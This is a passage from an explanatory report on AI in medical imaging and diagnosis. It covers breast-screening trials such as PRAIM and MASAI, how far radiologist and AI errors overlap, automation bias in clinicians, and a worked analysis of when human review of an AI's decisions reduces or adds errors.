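| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Warning shown, because the radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

A warning appeared for about one woman in 117, and about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Warnings this rare are less likely to cause alert fatigue than the sepsis alerts that flag one patient in five. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers diagnosed after a warning, 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim may be too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of the same scans.

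Radiologists also corrected the AI. They sent 8,032 scans that the AI had labelled normal to the consensus meeting and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the whole AI group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled normal, those 20 cancers would have been missed, but the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary reading, and the recall rate 15% lower.

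Eisemann and colleagues suggest that, because of automation bias, seeing the AI's "normal" label may make a radiologist less likely to recall a healthy woman. The same bias could make a radiologist overlook a cancer that the AI has wrongly labelled normal, and the study could not count cancers that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

PRAIM followed the introduction of the AI software into routine work. Radiologists chose a viewer for each scan, so women were not randomly assigned to reading with or without AI. This caused a serious bias, because radiologists could see the normal label before they chose, and the AI group received more of the easy scans. Some radiologists read all the scans labelled normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their usual software had better zoom functions, and marks made in different viewers did not display well together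 at consensus meetings.

To correct for this, the team gave most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the AI's label and the pair of radiologists. The adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
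| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Without adjustment, AI use was associated with more recalls, so the conclusion that AI found more cancers without increasing recalls depends on the statistical model. As a check, the team applied the same method to a comparison in which AI could have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, which is reassuring, although the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The research team also included Vara staff.

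### The MASAI trial in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this bias by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so MASAI tested triage and marks together, without a safety net like PRAIM's. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

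The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some grow after the screening, but others were already visible on the mammogram. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so finding only extra harmless cancers would not reduce their number. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

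| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and AI narrowly met that standard. The statement in ecancer that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12% is therefore stronger than the evidence. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

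The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from detecting more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness.

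Triage also carries a risk for women whose cancer gets a low score, because only one radiologist reads the scan. In the comparison of versions, the one used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that AI can take over part of the reading without making screening less safe, though a radiologist still read every scan. The trial covered one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

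### Why errors that do not overlap matter

A second check is useful only if it catches what the first one misses:

Cases missed by both = cases the radiologist misses × share of those cases that the AI also misses

Suppose a radiologist misses 50 of 1,000 brain haemorrhages (bleeds inside the skull) and an AI misses 100. If the AI's misses are unrelated to the radiologist's, it will catch about 45 of those 50, leaving about 5 that both miss. If the AI misses the same faint bleeds as the radiologist, it may miss all 50 and add nothing. Its overall sensitivity is 90% in both cases. A hospital that wants to use AI to catch missed findings therefore needs to know how it performs on the scans that the hospital's own radiologists get wrong.

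*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared AI alone with radiologists who could see the output of one of three commercial AI tools, in 67 Moscow medical organisations. Experts checked 3,409 brain scans, 1,101 of which showed a bleed. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI caught. The AI missed 45 others, which the radiologists caught, and it raised false alarms in 12.65% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists.

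The complete lack of overlap could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 12 × 45 ÷ 1,101, or about half a case, and there would be no overlap about 60% of the time. The result is evidence against a strong tendency for the AI and radiologists to miss the same bleeds, but it does not show that the AI is especially good where radiologists are weak. The experts also saw the radiologists' reports and the AI's results, which could have made them more likely to overlook a bleed that neither had reported.

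The radiologists had optional access to the AI's output for all 12 scans on which they missed a bleed, so this was also not a comparison of AI with unaided radiologists. They may not have opened the output, or they may have looked and disagreed. An alert that appeared only after a radiologist reported no bleed would have made these 12 warnings harder to overlook, but it would also have produced about 290 false alarms, or 24 for every bleed caught. There would be more false alarms per bleed caught in an ordinary emergency department, where far fewer than a third of scans show a bleed.

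That burden depends heavily on the product. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital, of which 176 (4.5%) showed a bleed. On-call radiologists, usually trainees, had read the scans first and found 152 of the bleeds. Specialists had reread them within a few days and found 168. Only one company agreed to be named.

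| | Sensitivity | False alarms in 3,726 scans without a bleed | Bleeds found by first reader and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 39 | 169 |
| Tool A | 61.4% | 105 | 158 |
| Tool B | 63.6% | 94 | 155 |

Tool B found 64% of all bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first reader had missed, so its errors overlapped heavily with the reader's. Aidoc found 17 of the 24. Together, the first reader and Aidoc would have matched the specialist's sensitivity, and the warning could have come while the patient was still in the emergency department instead of days later.

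Eight bleeds were missed by both radiologists but caught by at least one tool. The combined figures are a best case, though, because Järlevi and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every correct alarm and dismiss every false one. No one re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had classified as normal, so the study could not detect any bleed that the radiologists and tools all missed.

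In breast screening, AI and radiologists make more of the same errors than the Moscow result might suggest. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, in whom the AI located only 3 of the 18 cancers that radiologists had missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in 11. When radiologists looked at the 46 again, they judged that 19 had not been visible.

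### When AI spoils a correct diagnosis

A second opinion can correct a doctor's mistake, but it can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) counted both effects in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*. Three residents at a hospital in Leipzig, with three months to two years of experience reading children's X-rays, each judged 1,672 examinations. They recorded a diagnosis, then saw the AI's result and could revise it.

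AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, raising their accuracy from 87.5% to 90.1%. The average number of missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. The AI's own accuracy was 87%, about the same as the residents', so the improvement came from the AI and the residents making partly different errors, not from the AI being more accurate.

The residents' initial confidence was low in the cases where they changed their diagnosis, which suggests that AI mainly influences doctors who are already unsure. Two of the three became less confident after changing a right answer to a wrong one. A hospital could have residents consult a senior colleague when their confidence drops like this. The errors in Leipzig were the software's own, and experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice measure this kind of harm more directly.

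The AI's sensitivity also varied by injury. In a separate set of fractures that lead to lasting damage or lawsuits when missed, the AI found all 25 breaks at the top of the shinbone but only 17 of 25 on the outer side of the elbow. An inexperienced doctor might feel reassured when the AI marks nothing on an elbow X-ray. The study was retrospective and had no time limit, so it does not show how residents would use the AI with children waiting.

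### Patient outcomes and overdiagnosis

Most research on AI in imaging measures only accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 were retrospective and none measured patients' health outcomes. The MASAI trial measured interval cancers, which are closer to a health outcome, but it has not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer.

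AI may help women more by choosing who needs a better test than by rechecking the same mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which researchers used AI to select 1,315 women with normal mammograms but high risk scores and randomly assigned them to an additional MRI scan or none. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 3 women against 17. The difference is large, but it measures how early doctors found the cancers, and it reflects the MRI scan as much as the AI.

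Finding more cancers can also do harm. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have troubled the patient, who then goes through unnecessary treatment. The main concern in breast screening is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive. In PRAIM, the adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women with AI, while invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were therefore DCIS. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ, and about half of those 23 were high-grade, the type more likely to become dangerous.

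Nobody knows how many of these women benefited. Estimates of the share of DCIS that is overdiagnosed range from 20% to 91% (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, 2026). If that range applied to the extra DCIS in PRAIM, between about one in eight and just over half of all additional cancers would be overdiagnosed, not counting any harmless invasive ones. Longer follow-up should narrow this uncertainty, because detecting dangerous cancers early ought to lead to fewer interval cancers and fewer advanced cancers at later screenings. In November 2026, England began a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

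### Warnings that radiologists dismissed

In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 warnings they saw. Some of the women whose warnings were rejected may have had a cancer that the AI had correctly found, while others may have avoided a needless biopsy or treatment for harmless DCIS. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the figure of 204 cancers reflects only the warnings that radiologists accepted.

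Radiologists may be more likely to dismiss a finding from AI than one from a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists marks made by a first reader, either AI or a person. The radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. But they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks, while the published counts imply that they dismissed no correct marks made by a person. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, which may have made its correct marks less convincing.

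The London study already has the follow-up that PRAIM lacks. Before arbitration, either the AI or the first reader had recalled 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, about twice the share recalled by two human readers. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still recalled. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found 52.

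Many of these dismissals were reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the true position of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 cases, the AI had recalled the right woman but marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who examined the marked area would have found nothing there. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with areas that were not cancer. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still did not recall the woman.

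## How too much trust in AI produces wrong decisions

The arbitrators in London overruled an AI that was often right. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and follow an AI that is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from psychology to describe two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A clinician makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem because the AI did not flag it.

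### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the AI missed

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers supplied a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

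| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Their answers did not affect patient care, so they might have been more careful in clinical practice.

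Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues as evidence of omission errors. Ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. The study was small and, by design, included more AI errors than a screening centre would see.

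Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and readers behave as they did in this study. Without AI they would miss 29 of those 100, and with AI they would miss 61. Readers would still find more cancers overall with AI if its marks led them to more than 32 cancers among the other 900 that they would otherwise have missed. A study could therefore report a higher average detection rate with AI even though readers had become worse at finding the cancers the AI missed.

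Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that omission errors are harder to prevent and detect than commission errors, because clinicians can question the AI's advice but have nothing to question when it gives no alert. If a radiologist then overlooks a nodule, the hospital's incident report will record a human oversight, with no sign that the AI contributed. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but its argument fits the drop that Taib and colleagues measured.

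A radiologist may reasonably worry less about a scan when the AI raises no alert. If 5% of patients have a lung nodule and the software has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 0.3% of patients without an alert have a nodule. But if she also searches these scans less carefully, she is more likely to miss the few nodules that the software missed.

### Why clinicians accept wrong output

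One cause of automation bias is the effort that checking takes. An endoscopist can check a suspected polyp by looking at the marked spot. Checking a written diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one, so accepting it unchecked saves far more work. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested the idea.

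Rosbach and colleagues studied the effect of time pressure. They asked 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone and then, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had only ten seconds. A statistical model described their final answers roughly as a weighted average:

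Final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

With these weights, a pathologist who had estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29% (this leaves out a constant in the model). Psychologists call this pull towards a number "anchoring". Even partial trust in the AI can matter, because one common method of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure is 20%, the laboratory might go ahead with a test that can miss a mutation in such a sample, and the patient might receive the wrong treatment.

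Time pressure increased the weight participants gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Giving about half the weight to advice from a competent and independent source is often sensible. The participants' mistake was moving towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, although they moved less in those cases.

Divided attention is another likely cause. Most research links automation bias to multitasking, according to Rosbach and colleagues, but it also occurs when people have only one task. In imaging, marks shown from the start may change how a radiologist searches for abnormalities, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. Taib and colleagues found that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong.

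Clinicians also come to trust a tool that is usually right, because they learn from experience that checking it seldom changes anything. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI was wrong in 2.3% of readings, so a pathologist who checked every answer would have found one error in about 44 readings. Karraz and Shahin expect trust in a silent AI to grow in the same way, so a better tool could make omission errors more likely in the cases it misses. Dratsch and colleagues used the ten correct suggestions at the start of their experiment to build such trust, but every radiologist saw them, so the experiment did not measure how much they contributed.

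The effect of fluent explanations is less clear. Sánchez considers it plausible that the assured language of LLMs makes people accept more errors, but found no study that tested this directly. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which detailed explanations helped. Radiologists received GPT-4's advice, including its errors, in one of three formats, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did better than those who saw a short answer or a list of possible diagnoses. Written reasoning can persuade a reader, but it also contains statements that an expert can check. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes LLMs' rationales as double-edged.

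Individual differences are small by comparison. In the tumour-cell experiment, more experienced participants relied slightly less on the AI. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, although their confidence may have come from seeing that their answers matched the AI's.

### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references.

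Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
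|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The LLM gave wrong advice in only half of the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases with wrong advice. The physicians were free to ignore the LLM.

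The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. The comparison group received mostly good advice, which may have raised its score, so the difference may combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. For example, if physicians without AI would have scored 78%, harm from wrong advice would account for only about 5 of the 11.6 points between the unadjusted scores. Sánchez also notes that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the training reduced the effect.

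Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in reply to the trial that doctors do worse after getting wrong information from any source, including a textbook or a senior colleague. If they are right, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to bad information, but not that doctors trust machines too much.

A trial could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning physicians to receive wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, the same advice labelled as coming from an expert colleague, or no advice. If the AI label led to more errors than the colleague label, physicians would be deferring to the advice because they thought it came from an AI. If both labels increased errors equally compared with no advice, Zwaan and colleagues' explanation would be right.

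*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) made the central part of this comparison by attributing the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally under both labels. In the breast screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists were even more likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from AI. Both results support the critics' explanation. However, changing the label does not reproduce months of experience with a tool that is usually right, or the long, confident answers of a modern LLM, so the question remains open in those cases.

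Even if the critics are right about the cause, the risk to patients remains. An AI can comment on every patient, while a doctor may ask a colleague about only a few difficult ones.

### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

Before LLMs became common, many developers hoped that clinicians would recognise a faulty prediction if they could see what it was based on. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with written cases. The study recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states and randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with or without explanations that used the patients' images. Some of the predictions were systematically biased.

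The clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with working alone when they used an ordinary model with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they used a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not offset the harm. Yet the explanations did reveal the biased model's fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

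These results give less reason to expect that doctors who see the reasons for a score will notice when the score is wrong. A highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to contradict than a plain claim, such as the one about asthma in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, because the clinician has to work out which feature in that area the model used and whether it is relevant. She also does this after seeing the model's answer. Sánchez adds that explanations produced after a prediction only approximate the model's calculation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

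Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

### Two measures of reliance

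An increase in average accuracy can hide new errors, because a few correct answers lost to bad advice disappear among many gained from good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used two measures that separate these effects:

Adoption of correct advice = cases in which the physician switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases in which the physician was wrong and the AI was right

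Resistance to wrong advice = cases in which the physician kept a correct answer ÷ cases in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong

A physician who always follows the AI scores 100% on adoption and 0% on resistance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Ideally, a physician would score 100% on both. A low adoption score means that people are ignoring good advice, as happened among Penda's clinicians and the London arbitrators.

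Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts before it answers and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a famous source would not affect the physicians' judgement.

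Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where it could help and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where it could harm. Both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought a passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the answer | No passage seemed to support it |
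|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Developers add citations so that doctors can check the AI's answers. But a cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and a doctor who sees a relevant passage may feel that she has already checked the answer.

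The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. In the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in which a passage seemed supportive and one side was right. A physician who never deferred in these cases would have kept 23 right answers but left 121 wrong ones uncorrected. Deferring to a supported answer was therefore usually the better choice, which makes the remaining errors hard to avoid.

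The study does not establish that citations caused the drop in resistance from 92% to 35%. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive passages, and no group saw the answers without citations. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. The comparison includes only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% is 17% to 53%.

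Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported more trust in an LLM's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. This is evidence that citations increase trust, but the participants were not medical experts and the experiment did not measure their decisions.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues put it at about 7% in their tumour-cell experiment, and Guo and colleagues found harm from wrong advice in 0.2% of AI-assisted readings. Both figures use all readings as the denominator, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate can be broken down as follows:

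Harm rate = share of readings in which the AI is wrong and the clinician would have been right × share of those readings in which the clinician gives way

Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing to decide which estimates were correct. They counted a case as automation bias if the participant's first estimate was on the right side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (6.8%), split evenly between estimates made with and without time pressure. The rate is similar to the 6% to 11% that earlier research found in other medical fields.

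The AI in that experiment also led participants to correct 29 estimates, so by this measure it did slightly more harm than good. But on average it brought their estimates closer to the true percentages. Whether the AI helped overall depends on whether closeness or the 25% threshold matters more, and the threshold matters more for a patient who needs the sequencing test. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because a person who estimates the same image twice can cross 25% by chance. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

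In the lung pathology trial, eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without AI. Guo and colleagues therefore counted only the other 12 as harm, which is 0.2% of the 5,264 pairs.

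In the same trial, the 0.2% figure shows how rarely the AI turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one, but the 77.5% figure is more relevant to a hospital that expects its pathologists to catch the AI's mistakes. Pathologists in the trial reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong.

The published counts also allow a comparison with CORA on a common basis.

| | How often the AI was wrong | Right answers lost, as a share of all readings | Right answers lost, as a share of readings where the clinician was right and the AI wrong |
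|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors in about half of the images | 6.8% | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 13% | 2.3% | 35% (17 of 48) |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | 0.2% | At least 31% (12 of at most 39) |

As a share of all readings, the loss was about ten times as high with CORA as in the lung pathology trial. But when the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right, clinicians in both studies gave way about a third of the time or more. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the difference arose mainly because the pathologists received less wrong advice. They do not seem to have been much better at resisting it than the physicians who used CORA. In the Leipzig fracture study, where the AI was wrong about as often as CORA, residents abandoned a right diagnosis in 1.5% of cases.

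Researchers plant errors often enough to study their effects, which raises the average harm they measure. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half of the cases that one group saw. If an LLM made such errors in 5% of cases, and each lowered the score by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points instead of 14. This kind of experiment can show that doctors are vulnerable, but not how often they will make mistakes in practice.

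Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI makes by itself. An AI's own errors often occur in difficult cases that clinicians get wrong too, as the 81 shared errors in lung pathology show, so there are fewer correct diagnoses for it to overturn. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have diagnosed correctly, where it can do more harm but may be easier to notice.

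The task also matters. Pathologists often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells even without AI, and few could say with certainty that 29% is wrong. The type of a lung cancer is a more definite question, since pathologists can look for known features in the tissue. Other studies use a different measure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That figure compares decisions made with and without wrong advice, so it cannot be compared directly with 7% or 0.2%.

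All three studies in the table measured commission errors, because the AI gave an answer in every case. Their rates therefore exclude polyps, nodules and cancers that clinicians overlook because no alert appeared. A hospital that uses AI as a safety net also needs to know how often this happens, but there is much less evidence on it, and the study by Taib and colleagues had only ten readers.

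## Whether a human check improves an AI's decisions

A clinician who reviews an AI's output can correct its errors, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she does the first more often than the second. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one, so a check that protects patients now could harm them later.

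### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right answers that she spoils. The errors that remain after review are the AI's errors that she missed and the new ones that she made:

Final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review, the error rate is e. Review therefore helps only if

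ec > (1 − e)w

The table illustrates this with invented values. The AI makes 10,000 decisions, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors (c = 50%) but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (w = 2%).

| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 (6.8%) |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 196 | 296 (about 3%) |
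| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | About 200 | About 205 (about 2%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. Her review reduces errors by about a third when the AI is often wrong, but increases them by nearly half when the AI is wrong 2% of the time. With the most accurate AI, she introduced almost all the errors that remain after review. For these values of c and w, review reduces errors when the AI's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), or about 3.8%.

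In practice, c and w probably depend on the AI. A reviewer who has seen a tool give hundreds of right answers may overrule it less often, which lowers w, but automation bias then lowers c too. If she approves everything, both are zero, and the review takes her time without changing the error rate. If she ignores the AI, the final error rate is her own.

A doctor can improve the decisions of an AI that is more accurate than she is. For example, a doctor who gets 20% of cases wrong when working alone might still cut an AI's error rate from 10% to 6.8% if she overrules it only when she has good reason to. To do so, she has to recognise cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong.

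### When the corrected errors are the dangerous ones

The formula counts all errors equally, although sending home a patient with a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. Suppose 20 of the 200 errors in the table's second row are dangerous and the other 180 are minor. If a dangerous error counts as 10 points of harm and a minor one as 1 point, the AI's errors total 380 points.

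| | Errors | Points of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 380 |
| Reviewer corrects half of the dangerous errors and half of the minor ones, and adds only minor errors | 296 | 386 |
| Reviewer corrects 18 of the 20 dangerous errors and 82 minor ones, and adds only minor errors | 296 | 314 |
| Reviewer makes the same corrections, but one in ten of her own errors is dangerous | 296 | 490 |

The reviewer corrects 100 errors and adds 196 in each case, so the AI always makes fewer errors without review. Review reduces harm only when she mainly corrects dangerous errors and her own mistakes are minor. That could be realistic if, for example, she mostly errs by ordering extra tests. If she sometimes cancels an urgent referral that the AI got right, review could do more harm than the number of errors suggests.

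The PRAIM study of breast screening shows this trade-off in practice. When radiologists overruled the AI's "normal" label, they recalled about 94 women without cancer for every cancer they found. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall, which accuracy figures don't measure.

### The case for leaving the doctor out

Most medical organisations assume that a doctor with AI will give better care than AI alone. In the book *A Giant Leap*, the physician Robert Wachter expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues reject that assumption in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA.

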